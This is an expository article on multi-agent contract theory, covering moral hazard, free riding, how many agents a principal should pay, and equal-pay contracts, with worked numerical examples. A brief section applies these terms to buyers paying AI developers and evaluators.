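# How many agents should a principal pay? Contracts with several competing agents, and the case of AI developers and evaluators

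## The contracting problem and its terms

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to produce a result but cannot watch the work. Shareholders can have this problem with managers, and a government can have it with the company that builds its software. Economists have studied the problem formally since the 1970s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on the contract theory that grew out of it.

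The simplest models have a single agent. When there are several, the principal must also decide how many to pay. In a number of standard models the answer is a few, sometimes only one or two, because beyond that point paying another agent costs more than the agent adds or weakens the other agents' incentives. These results come from separate theorems with different assumptions, so the terms need careful definition to keep the results distinct.

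### One agent

Effort means anything costly that an agent can supply or withhold unseen, such as hours, care or computing power. The principal sees only a result, which also depends on luck, so a failure does not prove that the agent was idle. Moral hazard is the danger that the agent will therefore do less. To counter it, the principal uses a contract, a rule fixed in advance that sets the agent's pay for each observable result. The agent then chooses its best response, the effort that maximizes its expected pay minus the cost of that effort. The principal's payoff is the expected value of the result minus expected payments.

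An example from Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, is small enough to work by hand. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. An agent that idles bears no cost and always fails. An agent that works bears a cost of 0.25 and succeeds half the time. Suppose the contract pays an amount α on success. Working brings the agent 0.5α − 0.25 on average and idling brings 0, so the agent works only if α is at least 0.5. A smaller payment buys no effort, and a larger one buys no more effort than 0.5 does. The principal therefore offers 0.5 and keeps 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. (At exactly 0.5 the agent is indifferent. By convention it then does what the principal prefers, since a sliver of extra pay would settle the matter.)

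Hidden effort costs this principal nothing, because it would still have paid 0.25 for the work and kept 0.25 if it could watch the agent. But that depends on the idle agent never succeeding. If the idle agent succeeds one time in ten, work raises the chance of success by only 0.4, so the least the principal can pay for a success to motivate work is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The agent then expects to receive about 0.31 for effort that costs 0.25, and the principal's payoff drops to about 0.19. The 0.0625 the agent gains is its rent, meaning expected pay beyond the cost of effort and whatever the agent could have earned elsewhere. Ray (2012) derives the general formula in his lecture notes, *Microeconomics 2*: the rent equals the idle chance of success times the cost of effort, divided by the amount by which effort raises the chance.

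The principal cannot recover this rent because of limited liability, the rule that payments to an agent are never negative. Without the rule, it could charge an entry fee of 0.0625 and be as well off as before. Rents can be large. In an example from *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), an executive could earn 5 elsewhere, and effort that costs the executive 10 raises the chance of a 400 profit from 0.5 to 0.9. If the corporation could impose fines, it could hold the expected wage to 15. If pay cannot go below zero, it has to pay 25 after a good result and nothing after a bad one, so the expected wage is 22.5 and the executive receives a rent of 7.5. A principal with several agents may have to pay a rent to each of them.

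### Several agents

*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) explains that with a second agent, each agent's best response depends on what the others do. Suppose two copies of the agent from the first example are assigned to one project. The project has a 0.5 chance of success if only one of them works and a 0.75 chance if both do. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each agent 0.6 if it does.

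If the other agent idles, working raises the chance of success by 0.5 and the agent's expected pay by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. This is more than the cost of 0.25, so the agent works. If the other agent works, working adds only 0.25 to the chance of success and 0.15 to expected pay, so the agent idles. A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts in which every agent's effort is a best response to the others'. This contract has two. In each, one agent works and the other free rides, collecting 0.6 on success for doing nothing. The principal has promised a total of 1.2 for a success worth 1, so it loses 0.1 on average. When a contract has more than one equilibrium, much of this literature makes the generous assumption that the principal can recommend the one it prefers.

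An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which its effort raises the chance or value of success, given what the other agents do. The minimum pay that will motivate an agent is its cost of effort divided by its marginal contribution. In the example, the agents' efforts are substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less useful and so raises the pay needed to induce it. Efforts can also be complements, as when two firms build the two halves of a bridge and neither half is useful without the other.

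### Holmstrom's team result

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the classic treatment of free riding on a shared output. A team produces one output, which depends on every member's effort, and the members divide all of it among themselves. Effort is efficient when the last bit of each member's effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs that member. But a member will work that much only if it keeps everything the last bit adds. The members' shares of any extra output sum to one, so they cannot each keep all of it, and at least one has reason to work less than the efficient amount.

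That argument assumes that pay varies smoothly with output, but a sharing rule might have jumps in it. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes on Holmstrom's paper, gives a proof that covers every rule. Suppose one member slackens just enough to lower output by a small amount ε. Because nobody can tell who slackened, the drop in output must reduce every member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slackening, which is roughly ε near the efficient point. Total pay to n members must then fall by about nε. But the members divide the whole output between them, so total pay falls by exactly ε, which meets this requirement only if the team has one member.

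Let a team's output be the sum of its members' efforts, and let an effort of a cost the member who supplies it a²/2. The efficient effort is then 1 per member, so ten members could produce 10. If n members share the output equally, each keeps only 1/n of what it adds and chooses an effort of 1/n, so total output is 1 whatever the team's size. The team's surplus, output minus the cost of effort, is 1 − 1/(2n), which still rises slightly with each new member. Holmstrom's theorem implies that effort is below the efficient level in any team that shares its whole output, but not that a larger team is worth less than a smaller one. Models in which the best number of agents is small therefore need a further assumption.

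Holmstrom's remedy is to add a principal from outside the team who keeps whatever the members forfeit. With two members in the example above, the principal can pay each member 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. Efficient effort costs a member 0.5, so supplying it is a best response when the other member does too, and the principal keeps 0.8. A team without an outsider could hardly make the same threat credible, because the members would have to throw away the output themselves. Rasmusen doubts that they would discard an output of 99 because it was not 100.

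The remedy is fragile. According to Rasmusen, free riding returns if output is subject to random noise or the threshold is uncertain, because each member's effort is then no longer sure to decide whether the team reaches the threshold. The two-member example also has a second equilibrium in which both members idle, since neither would find it worthwhile to reach 2 alone.

### Three ways to pay

The contracts a principal can use depend on attribution, meaning its ability to tell which agent produced each part of the result. Three schemes recur in the literature.

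A principal who cannot attribute any part of the joint result to individual agents can still promise each agent a share of it. This is the setting of the two-agent example, and it leads to free riding.

If the agents submit separate entries that the principal can at least rank, it can run a contest and give a prize to the best. An agent's incentive then depends on how far effort improves its chance of winning, which depends on its competitors. The abstract of Holmstrom's 1982 paper states that "Competition per se is worthless". Holmstrom saw merit in comparing agents only as a way to extract information, for instance when a rival's poor result suggests that conditions were bad for everyone. Contests are also useful when the principal can rank entries but has no contractible measure of their quality.

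A principal with full attribution can pay each agent on its own measured result. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) analyses this scheme under limited liability. Each agent's outcome depends only on its own action, and the principal sees every outcome separately. An agent's expected pay therefore does not depend on what the others do, so agents cannot free ride. The principal's value may still depend on all the outcomes together.

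Suppose that in the running example the principal can now see which agent succeeded but needs only one success. It pays each agent 0.5 for its own success, an expected 0.25 per agent, and every agent works regardless of how many others there are. With one agent, the principal's expected profit is 0.25. With two, the chance of at least one success rises to 0.75 and expected pay to 0.5, so the profit is still 0.25. A third agent adds 0.125 to the chance of success but 0.25 to expected pay. The best number is therefore still one or two, but now because a duplicate success is worth nothing, not because of incentives. If every success were worth a separate 1, each agent would bring in a net 0.25, and the principal should hire as many as it could find.

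### The pool and the paid set

People who ask whether "more agents" are good for a principal often confuse two questions, one about the pool, which is every agent available, and one about the paid set, which is the agents whom the contract induces to work. A larger paid set can hurt the principal in the joint-result model. In the example with two copies of one agent, paying one agent leaves the principal 0.25, while getting both to work would require promising them, in total, more than the success is worth.

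In the model that Dütting and colleagues use, adding agents to the pool cannot lower the principal's payoff. The chance of success depends only on which agents exert effort, and the principal may give any agent a share of zero. An agent with a share of zero and a positive cost stays idle and changes nothing for the others, so the contract that was best before a newcomer arrived is still available and works as it did. The payoff can rise if the newcomer is cheaper or better. In this basic model, "the best number is small" therefore refers to the number of agents paid, not the size of the pool. Showing that extra candidates do harm requires a further assumption, such as a rule that forces the principal to pay everyone alike.

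Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2009), in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, study agents who sometimes succeed without effort, and find that the principal can gain by removing unpaid agents from the project. Suppose the running example also includes a bystander whose effort is too expensive to buy but who succeeds one time in five without trying, and that one agent's success is enough for the project to succeed. With the paid agent at work, the project succeeds with probability 0.6, up from 0.5. But it also succeeds with probability 0.2 if that agent idles, so the agent's marginal contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and its price rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The principal keeps 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, less than the 0.25 it had without the bystander. Babaioff and colleagues prove that when each agent has its own sub-task, removing unpaid agents can help, for some success probabilities,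 under every rule for combining the sub-tasks except the one that requires all of them to succeed.

### Who is who when the work is AI

When a government or a large customer pays AI developers for a system, the buyer is the principal and the developers are the agents. The developers' effort includes the staff, computing power and safety testing they put in, which the buyer cannot fully check.

These terms are harder to apply when an AI system does the work. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, imagine a brand that uses an AI agent to write a marketing campaign. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or per token (a short chunk of text), and the survey's alternative is to base payment on profit or audience engagement. Because the provider receives the payment, it is the agent in the contractual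 sense, and its hidden effort includes whether it runs a stronger model or a cheaper one. The AI system is an agent in its own right only to the extent that its behaviour responds to the rewards offered, and Feldman expects AI agents to depart from the classical assumptions about people.

Evaluators are also agents when a government, a buyer or a developer pays them to look for faults in a model. Their effort is how thoroughly they search, which is hard for the principal to observe because an evaluator that searched thoroughly and found nothing can submit the same clean report as one that barely looked.

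## Pay tied to one joint result

A principal who pays its agents in shares of one joint success must decide which agents get a share and how large each share should be. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues reduce both decisions to one formula. The case for paying only a few agents under joint pay follows from that formula.

### The least share that buys effort

Let success be worth 1 to the principal and failure 0. Write S for the set of agents who work, f(S) for the chance of success when exactly those agents work, and cᵢ for agent i's cost of effort. Agent i has the promise of a share αᵢ of the success. If it works alongside the rest of S, it expects αᵢ × f(S) − cᵢ. If it idles while the rest work, it saves the cost and still expects αᵢ × f(S without i), because the others may succeed without it. It works if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

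αᵢ × (f(S) − f(S without i)) ≥ cᵢ.

The bracket is the agent's marginal contribution, and dividing by it gives the minimum pay stated earlier, cost over marginal contribution. Paying anything after a failure would only make idling more attractive, and agents outside S need no share at all. The principal keeps whatever it has not promised away:

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S without i))) × f(S),

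where the sum runs over the agents in S. Almost any set can be made to work at some price. The exception is a set containing an agent whose effort is costly and adds nothing, since no share would motivate that agent. Designing the contract therefore comes down to finding the set with the largest g(S).

In the two-agent example from the previous section, the chance of success is 0.5 with one agent working and 0.75 with both. A single agent needs a share of 0.5 to work, which leaves the principal an expected 0.25. For both to work, each needs a share of 1, because each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.25. The principal would then owe 2 for a success worth 1, so g = (1 − 2) × 0.75 = −0.75.

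When effort costs 0.25, the second agent adds only 0.25, so the principal gains nothing by hiring it even if effort is visible. If effort costs only 0.1, a principal who could watch the work would pay each agent its cost and earn 0.4 with one agent and 0.55 with two, so it would hire both. With hidden effort, one agent needs a share of 0.2, which leaves the principal 0.4, while two agents need 0.4 each, which leaves it 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The principal therefore hires only one agent, solely because of moral hazard.

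### Why each extra agent costs more than the last

In that example the agents get in each other's way, because each makes the other's effort less useful. The limit on numbers does not depend on this. Take k identical agents who each add p to the chance of success, whatever the others do, at a cost of c. The marginal contribution is always p and the share per agent is always c/p. The principal's payoff is

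(1 − kc/p) × kp = kp − k²c.

The expected value of the project grows in proportion to the number of agents, but expected pay grows with its square. The payoff is highest near k = p/(2c), where the principal has promised away half of the success. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the best number is five:

| Agents paid | Chance of success | Total share promised | Rent per agent | Principal's payoff | Payoff if effort were visible |
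|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |

The drawback is that each agent is also paid when the project succeeds because of another agent's work. In a team of five, each agent receives 0.1 on success, and the project succeeds half the time, so each expects 0.05 for effort that costs 0.01, leaving a rent of 0.04. In general, the rent per agent is (k − 1)c, or c for each colleague.

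A sixth agent would raise the expected value of the project by 0.1. The principal would pay the sixth agent 0.06 on average. It would also pay each of the original five another 0.01 on average, because the success that triggers their pay would come more often. These payments total 0.11, so adding the sixth agent would lose the principal 0.01, even though that agent's effort is worth ten times what it costs.

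*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) shows that the earlier formula for a single agent's rent also holds for a member of a team. In a team, the other agents' work raises the chance that the project succeeds while this agent is idle, so an agent that would earn no rent working alone earns some when it has productive colleagues.

p/(2c) can be small or large, depending on the figures. If effort cost 0.001 instead of 0.01, the formula would give 50, but ten agents already make success certain, so the principal would pay all ten and keep 0.9. If success is worth v instead of 1, the best number is vp/(2c), so doubling the value of the project doubles the number of agents worth paying.

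A lemma in *Multi-Agent Contracts* leads to a more general ceiling. It applies when the agents' contributions simply add up or when the agents are substitutes, and it does not require them to be identical. Two constraints pull against each other. The promised shares cannot total more than 1, or the principal loses money. And the marginal contributions, which have to be large if the shares are to be small, cannot total more than f(S). Write mᵢ for agent i's marginal contribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

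(Σ √cᵢ)² ≤ (Σ cᵢ/mᵢ) × (Σ mᵢ) ≤ f(S) ≤ 1.

If every agent has the same cost c, measured as a fraction of what success is worth, the best set of agents to pay has at most √(1/c) members. When c is 1/100, the principal should never pay more than 10 agents. If it could observe their effort, it might pay as many as 100, since their costs would only have to total no more than the value of success. When c is 1/10,000, the two limits are 100 and 10,000. Hidden effort therefore reduces the largest team worth considering to roughly the square root of what it would be if the principal could observe effort.

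### When one success is enough, and when all must succeed

Babaioff and colleagues ask how the best set of agents to pay changes as the project becomes more valuable. In their model, each agent has its own sub-task, and the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. Their worked examples have two agents. Effort costs 1, and an agent completes its sub-task with probability 3/4 if it works and 1/4 if it doesn't. In one version, the agents are substitutes and one success is enough, as when two testers look for the same fault. In the other, they are complements and both must succeed.

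| | One success is enough | Both must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with 0, 1 and 2 agents working | 7/16, 13/16, 15/16 | 1/16, 3/16, 9/16 |
| Pay on success if only one works | 2.67 | 8 |
| Pay on success to each if both work | 8 | 2.67 |
| Rent per working agent, with one and with two | 1.17, then 6.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Project value at which the principal pays one agent | 5.8 | never |
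| Project value at which it pays both | 102.7 | 6 |
| Project value at which it would pay both if it could watch | 8 | 4 |

When the agents are substitutes, the second raises the chance of success by only 1/8, so to use both, the principal has to triple the first agent's pay and give the second the same amount. For project values from 8 to about 103, the principal should therefore use only one agent, even though it would use two if it could watch them work.

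With complements, by contrast, the principal promises less in total to two agents (5.33) than to one (8). A lone agent must be promised more because its effort is probably wasted, and a second agent's effort makes that less likely. The principal therefore never pays exactly one agent.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that both patterns hold for any number of identical agents. When one success is enough, the best set of agents to pay grows one agent at a time as the project's value rises. When all must succeed, the best set jumps from nobody to everybody at a single value, so a slight change in the project's value can create or dissolve the whole team. The jump occurs exactly when every smaller team costs more per unit of success it adds than the full team does. Ordinary complementarity, in which each agent's marginal contribution rises as others work, doesn't guarantee the jump when effort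 is hidden, but a somewhat stronger form does.

Much of the difference comes from the rents. When all agents must succeed, an agent that idles cuts the project's chance of success to a third of what it was, however many others are working. Its temptation to idle therefore doesn't depend on team size, and its rent stays at 0.5. When one success is enough, each added colleague makes an agent's idling matter less, so its rent rises.

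When agents differ, the principal can do best by leaving out a more productive one. In another example from the same paper, success is worth 200, effort costs each of three agents 1, and the first agent succeeds 95% of the time alone. The second and third each succeed only 1% of the time alone, but 99% of the time together. The principal does best to pay the second and third, even though the first is more productive than the second, both alone and alongside the third. When the first agent works, the third raises the chance of success by only about four percentage points, so the payment needed to motivate the third rises from about 1 to about 25. A principal who could observe effort would never choose a less productive agent over a more productive one with the same cost.

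The principal's loss from hidden effort also depends on whether the agents are substitutes or complements. Babaioff and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the payoff of a principal who can observe effort by the payoff of one who cannot, at the project value that makes this ratio largest. The ratio is at most 2n for n substitutes with equal costs, but it has no upper limit for complements. They conclude that a principal has more reason to invest in monitoring when its agents are complements.

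That advice depends heavily on using a ratio, but a principal deciding what to spend on monitoring should care about the amount of money at stake. With complements, the ratio peaks at the project value where the principal is indifferent between hiring the team and hiring nobody, and where its denominator may be close to zero. For five agents with the success rates above, the ratio is about 82, but the amount at stake is only 2.5 (five rents of 0.5) on a project worth about 32. In the two-agent examples, hidden effort costs the principal at most 1 with complements and as much as 13 with substitutes.

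### What the limit rests on

Paying the ten agents who each add 0.1 at a cost of 0.01 on one joint result leaves the principal nothing. If the principal could observe effort, the same work would be worth 0.9 to it. Relaxing any one of several assumptions lets the principal recover most or all of that 0.9.

**Entry fees.** Without limited liability, the principal could charge each of the ten agents a fee of 0.09, equal to its rent. An agent would still expect 0.1 from its share and bear a cost of 0.01, so it would break even and be willing to join. The principal would collect 0.9 in fees, and every agent whose effort adds more than it costs would be worth paying. In their introductory survey, Dütting and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it "rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions".

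Fees have drawbacks. Each agent must have the money in advance and must trust the other nine to work, since it makes a loss if even one of them idles. The principal also pays the agents the full value of a success, so it no longer gains when the project succeeds and has no reason to supply any help the project needs from it. The original two-agent example would be worse, because the principal would owe 2 on a success worth 1 and would be better off if the project failed.

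**Occasional monitoring.** The principal can do without fees if it sometimes observes effort directly, and Babaioff and colleagues point out in a footnote that it need not do so often. If the principal has a one-in-ten chance of observing whether a given agent works, it can pay the agent 0.1 when it sees the agent working and nothing otherwise. An agent that works then expects 0.01, which just covers its cost, so it earns no rent. The principal keeps the full 0.9, minus the cost of monitoring.

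**Individual results.** Suppose each agent has a 0.1 chance of achieving a separate success, worth 1 to the principal, and the principal can see whose success it was. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best contract here pays each agent its cost divided by its chance of success. For the ten agents that is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, the same amount each was promised under joint pay. But each agent now collects it only when it succeeds itself, a tenth of the time, so the principal again keeps 0.9. This assumes that an idle agent never succeeds. If idle agents sometimes did, the principal would owe each agent a rent, but that rent would not grow with the number of agents, so it would give no reason to stop at five.

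Attribution can also be partial. *Multi-Project Contracts* (2025) extends the model to a principal with several projects who assigns each agent to at most one of them and again sets pay at cost divided by marginal contribution. The same idea applies to a single project whose parts have separately visible results. If the principal splits the ten agents into two groups of five, and pays each group based on its own half of the value, each agent's pay depends on the work of four colleagues instead of nine. Total expected pay falls from 1 to 0.5, and the principal keeps 0.5, twice the most it could get from a single team of any size. With m equal groups the payoff becomes kp − k²c/m, which matches the joint-pay formula at m = 1 and full individual attribution at m = k.

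**Complementary efforts.** In the final case, the cost is still 0.01 and success is still certain when all ten agents work, but the project fails if even one of them idles. Each agent's marginal contribution is now 1 instead of 0.1. A share of 0.01 is enough to make each agent work, so the shares total 0.1 and the principal keeps 0.9. No agent earns a rent, because an idle agent has no chance of being paid. The square-root ceiling also no longer applies, because each agent's marginal contribution is the whole success. With fifty such agents, the principal would still keep 0.5.

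This result depends more than the others on the assumption that the principal can pick its preferred equilibrium. If one agent expects another to idle, its own effort is useless and it idles too, so a contract that gets everyone to work can equally well get nobody to work. In the two-agent example with complements, the principal can rule out the bad outcome by paying one agent slightly more than 8, enough to make it work whatever the other does. The other then works for 2.67. But the total promised doubles, and so does the project value at which the team becomes worth hiring, from 6 to 12. (Equilibria in which agents randomise can also help the principal when agents are substitutes but not when they are complements, according to Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2010), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*.)

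The principal also cannot freely drop agents from the team when their efforts are complements. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows more than the agents about the conditions they face, such as how hard the task is. If the agents' efforts are substitutes, the principal can tell them everything and drop those whose effort turns out to matter little. Dropping an agent never raises the pay the others require, and the principal earns at least three quarters of what it would under the best policy of selective disclosure. With complements, dropping one agent may cause the project to fail. The paper gives a two-agent example in which the principal earns nothing if it discloses everything but makes a profit if it discloses nothing.

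### Finding the best set

The principal only has to compare team sizes when the agents are identical. But thirty agents who differ can form more than a billion teams, and there is no obvious way to use g(S) to search them.

The difficulty appears even when contributions simply add up. Suppose that agent i adds pᵢ to the chance of success at a cost of pᵢ². Its share is then pᵢ. If the paid agents' contributions sum to P, the principal's payoff is (1 − P) × P, which is highest when P is one half. If all the candidates' contributions sum to 1, the principal can reach that maximum exactly when the contributions can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is the partition problem. Nobody knows a method for it that is fast on every list, and Feldman sketches a proof of hardness that starts from it. The ten identical agents are an easy instance,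 since any five will do. The difficulty matters little in practice, because a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best payoff.

When agents are substitutes, the amount the principal must pay each one depends on who else is on the team, and good approximations are harder to find. The algorithm in *Multi-Agent Contracts* runs quickly but guarantees the principal only 1/258 of the best possible payoff, or about 1/643 if it can only look up the chance of success for one team at a time. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) improved these guarantees to 1/3.287 and 1/6.128. *Transparency in Team Contracts*, from November 2026, raises the second to 1/2.311, so a principal can now be sure of at least 43% of the best payoff.

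No fast method can close the gap completely. A result Dütting and colleagues first published in 2025 implies that, for some teams of substitutes, guaranteeing more than about 97% of the best payoff takes a number of look-ups that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Feldman and colleagues found a similar barrier in a much more orderly setting, where a team's value comes from matching its members to tasks. Removing one agent can force a chain of reassignments among the rest, so an agent's marginal contribution still depends on the whole team.

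Complements are even harder in general, and no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But some important cases are easy. When every sub-task must succeed and effort costs every agent the same, Babaioff and colleagues show that the principal can rank the agents by the ratio of their success chances with and without effort, then check only the top one, the top two and so on. With thirty agents, that means checking 31 options, including paying nobody.

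The problem can also be hard with a small team. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who each choose among many actions instead of just working or idling. When the actions are complementary, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even with two agents, unless P = NP.

Candidates may also not all be available at once. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), agents arrive one at a time and the principal must make each an offer that it cannot later withdraw. When the agents are substitutes, the principal can still secure a fixed fraction of what it would have earned had it known in advance who would arrive, provided that the agents decide whether to work only after all the offers are out. It does this by offering each recruit twice the share that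 would be needed if hiring stopped there, and accepts that some recruits will end up idle. If each agent must decide as soon as it receives its offer, the guaranteed fraction shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

All of these methods assume that the principal knows, or can look up, the chance of success for any team it might assemble. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan asked where such figures would come from in a footnote to *Combinatorial Agency*, the conference paper that introduced the model with separate sub-tasks. If the principal overestimates an agent's marginal contribution, it offers too small a share and the agent idles. If it underestimates the contribution, it pays more than it had to and may turn away an agent it should have hired.

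## One pay rule or one fixed budget for all agents

The contracts in the previous section offer each agent the least that will induce it to work, so two agents doing the same job can receive very different amounts. Many principals cannot pay that way. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, point to civil services and public schools, where pay scales tied to rank or seniority leave little room for individual terms. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, mention Suma Wholefoods, a British cooperative that pays all its workers equally. A principal may also not know which agents have high costs.

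### One rate for every success

Paying agents for their own results removed the limit on numbers in the previous section. A common rate brings it back. Suppose five agents each succeed half the time if they work and never if they idle, and each success is worth 1. Their costs of effort are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. To work, they need payments per success of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 (cost divided by chance of success, as before). A principal who can tailor pay hires all five and keeps 1.25. A principal with one rate must set it high enough for the costliest agent it wants:

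| Agents paid | Common rate | Payoff with the common rate | Payoff with tailored rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The fourth agent would produce 0.5 on average and receive 0.35, a gain of 0.15 for the principal. But to attract it, the principal would have to raise the other three agents' rate from 0.5 to 0.7, which would cost 0.3. The principal therefore stops at three, even though no agent free rides and no success is a duplicate.

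Brüstle and colleagues analyse this problem for agents with any costs and success chances. A common rate attracts the agents who need the lowest rates, so the principal only has to rank agents by the rate they need and choose how many to attract. Its payoff from the first k agents is (1 − the k-th agent's rate) × the expected number of successes.

Paying every agent the same rate loses the most, relative to tailored rates, when the principal would earn the same however many agents it paid at a common rate. Suppose all agents are equally likely to succeed, and the principal's margin on the k-th agent (1 minus the rate that agent needs) is 1/k of its margin on the first. With a common rate, the principal earns the lowest margin on all k agents, so its total is the same for every k. With tailored rates, it earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times as much. That sum is about 2.9 for ten agents and 7.5 for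 a thousand, and no set of costs makes the ratio worse when all agents are equally likely to succeed. The loss is small when every agent needs only a low rate. If none needs a rate above 0.2, for example, a common rate secures at least 80% of the tailored payoff.

The same figures apply to a principal who doesn't know the costs. Brüstle and colleagues point out that setting one rate for n known agents is mathematically the same problem as setting a rate for a single agent who is equally likely to be any of n types.

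When there are several kinds of work, a common price list creates a further problem, because an agent may take a job meant for someone else. *Optimal Common Contract with Heterogeneous Agents* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two jobs, worth 8 and 10 to the principal. The principal can see which job each agent does. The two jobs would cost the first agent 5 and 9, and the second agent 4 and 2. With tailored pay, the principal would give the first agent 5 for the first job and the second agent 2 for the second job, and keep 3 + 8 = 11. With a common price list, the second agent could take the first job for 5 and make a profit of 1. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the pay for the second job to 3, and keeps 10. Finding the best price list is NP-complete in general, but it is easy if the agents can be ranked from weak to strong and the stronger agents' cost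 advantage grows from each job to the next.

When any agent can accept the rate, a larger pool of candidates can also hurt the principal. In the earlier example, where the principal needs only one success but pays for every success, the best number of agents was one or two. But a rate just above 0.5 makes every candidate work, so with four candidates the principal loses money and would do better to withdraw the offer. A larger pool does no such harm if each success adds its own value for the principal.

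### Pay that varies with the number of successes

Brüstle and colleagues call a contract anonymous if it pays every successful agent the same amount, which may depend on how many agents succeed. For example, the principal could pay 0.5 if only one agent succeeds and nothing if two do.

An agent's best response again depends on what the others do. Brüstle and colleagues prove that every anonymous contract has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises, but there may be several, and they can leave the principal with very different profits. Suppose one agent succeeds 2% of the time at a cost of 0.01 and another succeeds 99% of the time at a cost of 0.495. Under the contract just described, the principal keeps 0.495 in one equilibrium, where only the stronger agent works, and 0.01 in another, where only the weaker agent works. In the second equilibrium, the stronger agent stays idle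 because the 2% chance that the other's success would void its pay makes working unprofitable. A flat rate has a single equilibrium (apart from ties), so the principal's profit does not depend on which equilibrium the agents settle on.

A flat rate also does nearly as well as the best anonymous contract in the worst case, as long as payments cannot be negative. When some agents are far more likely to succeed than others, even the best anonymous contract can fall short of tailored pay by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of success.

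If all the agents have different chances of success, an anonymous contract with fines can earn the principal as much as tailored pay. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.1 and another succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 0.01. The principal pays 0.9 for a lone success and fines both agents 0.85 if both succeed. Each agent then expects to receive exactly its cost, because the two face different odds that the other will succeed. The principal keeps 0.79, compared with 0.72 under the best flat rate. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting a contract that fines them for succeeding, so the result is more useful for showing how much limited liability matters than as advice.

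### Equal shares of a joint result

When the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds, equal pay means giving every paid agent the same share. Ding and colleagues call such contracts non-discriminatory. The principal still chooses whom to pay, but the common share must be the largest that any of those agents needs to be willing to work. If that share is α and k agents work, the principal keeps (1 − kα) × f(S).

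*Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives a small example. Effort costs each of two agents 0.05, and it raises the chance of success by 0.5 for the first and by 0.25 for the second. Tailored shares are 0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker agent's share is twice the stronger one's. The principal keeps 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. With equal shares of 0.2, the principal keeps 0.45. It would keep the same amount by paying only the stronger agent, so the equal-pay rule eliminates the gain from the second agent.

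Equal pay can shrink the set of paid agents much further. In a construction from Feldman and colleagues, the i-th agent adds 1/i as much to the chance of success as the first agent does, and needs 1/i as large a share. Suppose there are 1,000 such agents, who together make success certain and need shares that total one half. With tailored pay, the principal hires them all and keeps 0.5. With equal pay, hiring them all would require giving each agent the first agent's share, about 0.067, for a total of 67 times the project's value. The principal does best by paying only the first four agents and keeping about 0.20.

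Ding and colleagues bound the loss from using one pay rule when contributions add up or the agents are substitutes. They sort the agents by the share each needs, largest first, and divide them into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Paying everyone in a group the highest share needed in that group costs no more than the original contract, since the agents in earlier groups were all receiving at least that much. The groups' separate chances of success add up to at least that of the whole team. With 1,000 agents there are ten groups, so at least one group must give the principal at least a tenth of the payoff from the tailored contract. Ding and colleagues conjectured that the worst possible loss for n agents grows more slowly, only as fast as log n / log log n. Feldman and colleagues proved this bound, even when each agent chooses among many actions. But they also found that the loss can grow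 at least as fast as √n if the only restriction is that two groups never achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone, which allows some complementarity.

Allowing modest pay gaps recovers part of the loss. For two agents who are substitutes or whose contributions add up, Ding and colleagues find that the tailored payoff is at most 1 + 1/√(β + 1) times the restricted one, where β is the largest permitted ratio between the two shares. Equal pay therefore secures at least 59% of the tailored payoff. A ratio of 3 secures 67% and a ratio of 9 secures 76%. (The cooperatives in Spain's Mondragon Corporation use wage ratios between those two figures.)

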